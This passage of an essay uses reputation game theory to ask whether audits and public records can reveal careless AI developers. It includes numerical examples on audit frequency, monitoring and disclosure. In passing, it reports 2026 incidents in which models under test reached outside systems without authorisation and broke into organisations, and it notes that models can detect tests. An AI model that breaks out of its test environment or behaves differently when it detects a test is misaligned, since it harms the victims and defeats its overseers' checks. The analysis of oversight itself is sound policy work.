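4. A careless developer would not choose careful conduct if customers knew its type. Customers also have a single best response to careful conduct, such as buying.
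5. Customers know the whole public record and use Bayes' rule to interpret it.

If the developer is careless, customers' belief that it is careful then falls towards zero with probability 1. By Bayes' rule, they also eventually recognise a careful developer.

The proof is by contradiction. If a careless developer could keep a false reputation for ever, customers updating by Bayes' rule would eventually settle on a probability above zero that it is careful. That can happen only if they no longer learn anything about the developer's type from new results. Since results depend on conduct, customers must by then expect a careless developer to behave just like a careful one. They therefore trust the developer whatever its type, even after a bad result. Once the careless developer realises this, it cuts corners, because it would lose almost nothing by doing so. But its results would then differ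 from a careful developer's, so customers' beliefs could not have settled.

Suppose a developer passes an audit 90% of the time if it delivers what it advertises and 70% of the time if it does not. Delivering costs 12 per audit period. Cutting corners once saves that 12 but raises the chance of a failed audit by 20 percentage points, so it is profitable unless a failure would cost more than 60 in future profits. A failure may well cost that much while customers are still forming their opinion of the developer, but after dozens of passes, one more failure hardly changes that opinion. The developer can then profit from a single lapse, but repeated lapses lower its pass rate, which customers can see over a long record.

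This is compatible with Fudenberg and Levine's result that a patient player can profit from a reputation, because a false reputation can be lucrative even if it is temporary. Mailath and Samuelson give an example in which a firm would earn an average of 1 per period if customers knew its type. If customers see even a small chance that it is committed to high effort, and the firm is patient enough, it can expect to average more than 1.75, with later profits counting for less. In one such equilibrium, the firm almost certainly reaches a point after which customers always get low effort. Its average is still high because the profitable periods come first.

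*Trust and Betrayals* (2020) finds something similar in a model without committed types. Outsiders learn about the patient player only during an initial phase. The player still earns more than it would have if outsiders had known its type from the start.

### Why perfect observation can hide a developer's type

The theorem depends on the noise in the results. If customers saw every lapse at once, a careless developer could keep its reputation permanently by never lapsing. A single lapse would reveal its type and end customers' trust. In the earlier example, future trust was worth 72 to the developer and a lapse saved only 12, so it would behave carefully every year. Customers would get the safety they paid for without ever learning the developer's type.

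Noisy monitoring, by contrast, eventually reveals who is careless, because careless developers find it worthwhile to lapse. A regulator that cares about safety should therefore prefer perfect monitoring, even though it would learn less about developers' motives.

News that does not depend on a developer's current conduct, such as a former employee's account of its priorities, can reveal the developer's type even under perfect monitoring. Mailath and Samuelson describe an analysis by Hu in which customers receive one such piece of news each period. If each piece is wrong less than about 22% of the time, reputation no longer guarantees a patient firm any gain. Customers will soon learn the firm's type whatever it does, so it has less to gain by imitating a committed firm.

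### Lapses that leave no public trace

The third premise, that careless conduct changes the public record, is doubtful for many claims by AI developers. If a developer switches off its internal monitors for a month and nothing visibly goes wrong, outsiders see the same record they would have seen with the monitors running. Their belief therefore stays at 0.4, no matter how long the record gets.

Given that belief, whether outsiders trust a developer depends on how much confidence they need. Customers who need 30% confidence trust every developer, including the careless ones, while those who need 50% trust none, so a careful developer gets nothing for its effort. In either case, a careless developer can go undetected indefinitely without any special skill at deception.

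Carelessness that raises the risk of a catastrophe makes a clean public record less likely. But by the earlier calculation, it could take nearly 290 years without a catastrophe to raise an observer's credence that a developer is careful to 0.9. Models that can detect tests further weaken the link between carelessness and the public record.

An audit can show outsiders whether a developer is as careful as it claims, but only on the claims the audit covers. Outsiders might learn within months that a developer missed a promised deadline and still know nothing about its monitoring. The missed deadline is evidence about the monitoring only if the same disposition affects both.

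### When careful conduct pays anyway

The fourth premise can fail for a better reason. If audits and fines make lying unprofitable, a careless developer will tell the truth even when everyone knows its motives. Its reputation for accurate claims can then last indefinitely, and its conduct justifies it. The same applies to safety work that customers pay for, such as making models follow instructions reliably.

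*Trust or Check?* (2026) models populations of AI users and developers who deal with each other repeatedly, with some users basing their trust on past performance. Stronger punishment for unsafe conduct makes safe development more attractive in the long run. Repeated dealings alone do not guarantee safety, because unsafe strategies can persist or even dominate when regulators' enforcement is weaker.

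Customers can also punish a developer by leaving it. *Replacement and Reputation* (Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei, 2025) studies voters who observe a politician's performance and decide whether to replace them. Some politicians always make an effort, while others may shirk. Good long-run outcomes are always attainable in the model, though this does not guarantee them. AI customers also have few alternatives, and they may stay with a careless developer because it has the best AI model.

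### When the developer changes

The first premise is also weak, because people, owners and strategies change at AI developers. Outsiders who know this can't be sure of a developer's type for long. Mailath and Samuelson give the example of a regular customer who has a bad meal at a good restaurant and may suspect that something has changed since the last visit.

Suppose that each quarter there is a 5% chance that new people take control of a developer, a 40% chance that any new people are careful, and outsiders do not see the change. If outsiders start out certain that the developer is careless and learn nothing more, the probability they assign to it being careful rises to 0.07 after a year and 0.26 after five years. If they start out certain that it is careful, that probability falls to 0.97 after one quarter and continues towards 0.4. Because old evidence becomes less informative over time,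 a disgraced developer slowly regains some trust, while a trusted one needs to keep providing new evidence to stay trusted.

Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson (2012), in *Impermanent types and permanent reputations*, calculated a minimum for what a long-lived player earns under these conditions, both at the start and after any possible history. If the player is patient enough, replacements are rare enough and outsiders consider a wide enough range of types, this minimum approaches what the player would earn if it could publicly commit to the most profitable conduct. Reputation therefore remains valuable even after a disgrace.

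Their result concerns the player's earnings and does not show that a careless developer can deceive outsiders permanently. It also holds only if the player is patient, and a developer that expects to win or lose a race within a few years may not be patient enough.

Such models depend on the assumption that nobody outside sees the replacement. Outsiders can see some changes at AI developers, such as OpenAI disbanding its Superalignment team and Anthropic selling shares to the public, but they are less likely to notice when a different manager gains the authority to approve releases. A developer also has a reason to publicise a change of leadership after a scandal, since outsiders who believe the change is real will give less weight to the old record. An auditor inside the company could check whether the people who approve releases had really changed.

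### Outsiders who stop looking

Reading a system card takes hours, and commissioning an audit can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The fifth premise, that outsiders know the whole record, ignores this time and expense. Suppose a customer loses 20 by trusting a careless developer, and a check costs 1. On average, a check saves at most 20 times the probability that the developer is careless. Once customers think the developer is at least 95% likely to be careful, no customer gains by checking.

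A careless developer that reaches this point faces no further checks, but few reach it if outsiders have interpreted the evidence correctly. If outsiders initially put the probability that a developer is careful at 0.4, Bayes' rule implies that at most 3.5% of careless developers ever reach 0.95. If a check cost 5, customers would stop checking at 0.75, and up to 22% of careless developers could get that far. Cheaper checks therefore make it harder for a careless developer to gain a lasting reputation for being careful.

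*Information Acquisition and Reputation Dynamics* (Liu, 2011) models customers who pay for each past period they want to see. An opportunistic firm behaves well until its misconduct is further back than any customer will pay to look. It exploits customers when they trust it most, then starts to rebuild its record.

Mailath and Samuelson work through a simple version of Liu's model in which each customer sees only the firm's last action. After a high effort, an opportunistic firm makes a low one, because its next customer sees only the high effort and trusts it. After a low effort, it makes a high effort half of the time, until it has a good record again. This cycle never ends, and in the long run the firm makes a high effort in a third of periods. This version requires at least half of all firms to be good, although the general model does not.

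AI developers replace their models every few months, so outsiders have a reason to read only the latest system card. That would give a developer the short public memory that these cycles depend on. A customer who wants to avoid being exploited should look up how the developer handled its last several releases, even if those models are no longer sold.

Outsiders can also leave the checking to one another. Suppose a check costs 5 and protects every customer, and that this protection is worth 10 to each of them. A lone customer would always check. With several customers, each hopes another will pay for the check, and in the equilibrium where they all behave the same way, each checks only some of the time.

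| Customers | Value of one check to all of them | Chance that nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0% |
| 2 | 20 | 25% |
| 10 | 100 | 46% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 50% |

As the group grows, the check becomes more valuable to it but less likely to happen. Vaccination has a similar problem, because each person benefits when others are immune and so has less reason to get vaccinated. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) cites a model in which this free-riding makes people vaccinate over a shorter period than would be best for society. For safety claims, a levy on all developers that paid for one published audit would avoid the problem.

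Customers who copy one another may learn even less. *Reputation Building under Observational Learning* (2020) shows that learning can be arbitrarily slow and that reputation can fail to reward good conduct, even when each outsider cares only about the present. For example, a bank that chooses a developer because other banks use it makes that developer look more widely trusted but adds no evidence about its safety.

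Even customers who know a firm's full record can misread it. In a model by Jehiel and Samuelson, customers wrongly assume that an opportunistic firm makes a high effort with the same probability in every period. A patient firm exploits this by making a high effort just often enough to keep its record barely acceptable to customers, who never learn that it is opportunistic. Outsiders who judge AI developers by their average incident rate could make the same mistake if a developer takes its risks when its record is best.

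However, publishing less information can sometimes improve conduct. Mailath and Samuelson describe a model by Ekmekci in which a ratings agency sees all of a firm's results but publishes only its current rating, chosen from a small set. Customers avoid a firm with a low rating, so the firm works hard except while customers are punishing it. Customers do not see enough to work out the firm's type, and its incentive to make an effort never disappears. A regulator could use this approach for AI developers if honest and competent auditors produced the ratings.

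### How long it takes to tell developers apart

Under the impermanent-reputation theorem, a false reputation eventually disappears, but the theorem sets no limit on how long this takes. *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) extends the result to outsiders whose beliefs the long-lived player cannot observe, and shows that false reputations disappear at a uniform rate across all equilibria of a given game. No equilibrium can therefore sustain a false reputation far longer than all the others do, but the common rate could still be very slow.

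The table uses the same audits as before, which a developer passes 90% of the time when it delivers and 70% when it does not. It assumes that outsiders know how often careless developers cut corners and that the audit results are typical. The last two columns show how long outsiders' belief that a careless developer is careful takes to fall from 0.4 to 0.05.

| Share of periods in which it cuts corners | Pass rate | Audits needed | Time with quarterly audits |
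|---|---|---|---|
| All | 70% | 17 | 4 years |
| Half | 80% | 57 | 14 years |
| A tenth | 88% | 1,200 | 300 years |

A developer that always cuts corners would have released many new models before outsiders were confident that it was careless. One that cuts corners only occasionally would in practice never be found out this way, even though every premise of the theorem holds. Such slow detection doesn't help anyone who has to decide this year which developers to trust.

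Auditors can detect careless developers much sooner if they collect evidence more often. If an auditor drew 100 independent samples a week from a developer's monitoring logs, and each was as informative as one audit in the table, even the developer that cuts corners a tenth of the time would be exposed in about 12 weeks. Real samples would be less independent, because one configuration error can affect thousands of log entries. The calculation is still a reason to prefer continuous access to records over occasional visits.

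### Which conditions produce which outcome

| Conditions | Careless developers' conduct | Outsiders' beliefs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lapses leave no public trace | Careless | Stay the same for both types | Persistent pooling, with harm |
| Customers see every lapse, and future trust is worth more than a lapse saves | Careful | Can stay the same for both types | Persistent pooling, with good conduct |
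| Audits and fines make careful conduct profitable | Careful | Can stay the same for both types | Persistent pooling, with good conduct |
| All five premises hold | Careful at first if the developer is patient; eventually careless | Come apart, perhaps very slowly | Temporary pooling, then separation |
| The developer can change unseen | Can vary indefinitely | Never settle | Reputations that rise and fall |
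| Outsiders see only the recent past | Alternates between careful and careless | Recover after each good spell | Recurring pooling |
| Careless developers cannot afford a signal that careful ones send | Careless | Come apart at once | Separation |

One developer can fit several rows. Its dated promises may leave a clear record while its internal monitoring leaves none, and outsiders may check the record of those promises only as far back as the last model.

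For claims about internal practice, the first row probably best describes most AI developers before 2026, when outsiders had little access to their records. The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI could move some of those claims into the fourth row, but claims by developers without such evaluators would stay in the first. Regulators would also have to keep sending capable inspectors, since a run of missed audits can persuade developers that nobody can check.

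### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed or confirmed that models under test had reached outside systems without authorisation. These incidents gave outsiders a rare chance to compare how developers behave when something goes wrong.

An incident does little to help outsiders tell which of the four developers are careful. Suppose a careful developer has a 60% chance of such an incident in a year and a careless one has a 90% chance. If outsiders initially think a developer is 40% likely to be careful, an incident lowers that estimate to 31%. The estimate falls equally for all four, so outsiders should trust the whole group less but have no new reason to prefer one member.

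A fair comparison of the companies would need to account for how many tests of autonomous hacking each one ran, how dangerous those tests were and what share of the logs it searched. The incidents may also have a common cause, such as similar training methods, in which case they are better evidence about the technology than about the companies.

How the companies disclosed the incidents could be more informative. Hugging Face announced in July that it had been attacked, and OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents a few days later. OpenAI's admission and its agreement to let METR investigate came after the attack was public, so they are weak evidence of candour.

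At the end of July, Anthropic announced that its models had broken into three organisations during tests dating back to April. Anthropic may not have noticed the break-ins earlier, or it may have known and waited. Outsiders should judge these very differently, since the first suggests poor monitoring and the second concealment. The announcement came soon after OpenAI's troubles, which may have prompted Anthropic to search its records or to publish what it already knew.

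The same questions apply to Meta and Google. A company that announces an incident unprompted shows more candour than one that confirms it only after a victim or journalist has raised it. How quickly a company discloses also matters, but outsiders have to measure this from the day the company first knew. A company that publishes within a week of discovering an incident may still have overlooked it for months.

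Suppose careful developers announce 80% of their incidents before anyone asks, and careless ones announce 40%. An unprompted announcement then raises the belief that a developer is careful from 0.31 to 0.47, slightly above its level before the incident. But if the victim has already gone public and both types would confirm the incident, a confirmation leaves the belief at 0.31.

By this standard, Anthropic's announcement seems somewhat better evidence of candour than OpenAI's. The difference is small, though, and partly due to luck, because Hugging Face spoke before OpenAI could. If one of Anthropic's victims had spoken first in April, the two companies might have looked much alike. The incidents therefore do not reliably distinguish the four developers.

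### What would show persistent pooling

To show harmful persistent pooling, researchers would need to track the same developers over several years, measuring their conduct separately from what outsiders believe about them. They would look for lasting differences in how carefully the developers acted, without matching differences in how much outsiders trusted them.

Data on developers' conduct would have to come from auditors who applied the same checks to every developer, chose their samples at random and looked at old records as well as current ones. For example, they could measure how often internal monitoring was running when the developer said it was. METR's work inside Anthropic may eventually provide some such data, but data from one company can't show how developers differ.

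Beliefs about developers would have to be measured among people with something at stake. Regular surveys could ask business customers how likely they think each developer is to keep a specific safety promise. Comparing insurance premiums for the same kind of accident at different developers would be better, since an insurer loses money when it misjudges a developer.

Anthropic and OpenAI have received identical safety grades, and both companies' sales are growing. This could mean that outsiders cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one, that the two companies behave about equally well, or that customers see a difference but buy for other reasons. Nobody can tell which explanation is right without a measure of how the companies behave.

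The record is also too short. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, about 13 quarters before the end of 2026. Quarterly audits since then, with tests as good as those in the example, would have produced fewer than the 17 results needed to expose a developer that always cut corners. Researchers who find no difference in trust after three years therefore cannot tell whether outsiders are learning slowly or not learning at all. They could shorten the wait by using the dated logs that developers already hold, if developers have kept them intact and let auditors choose the samples.
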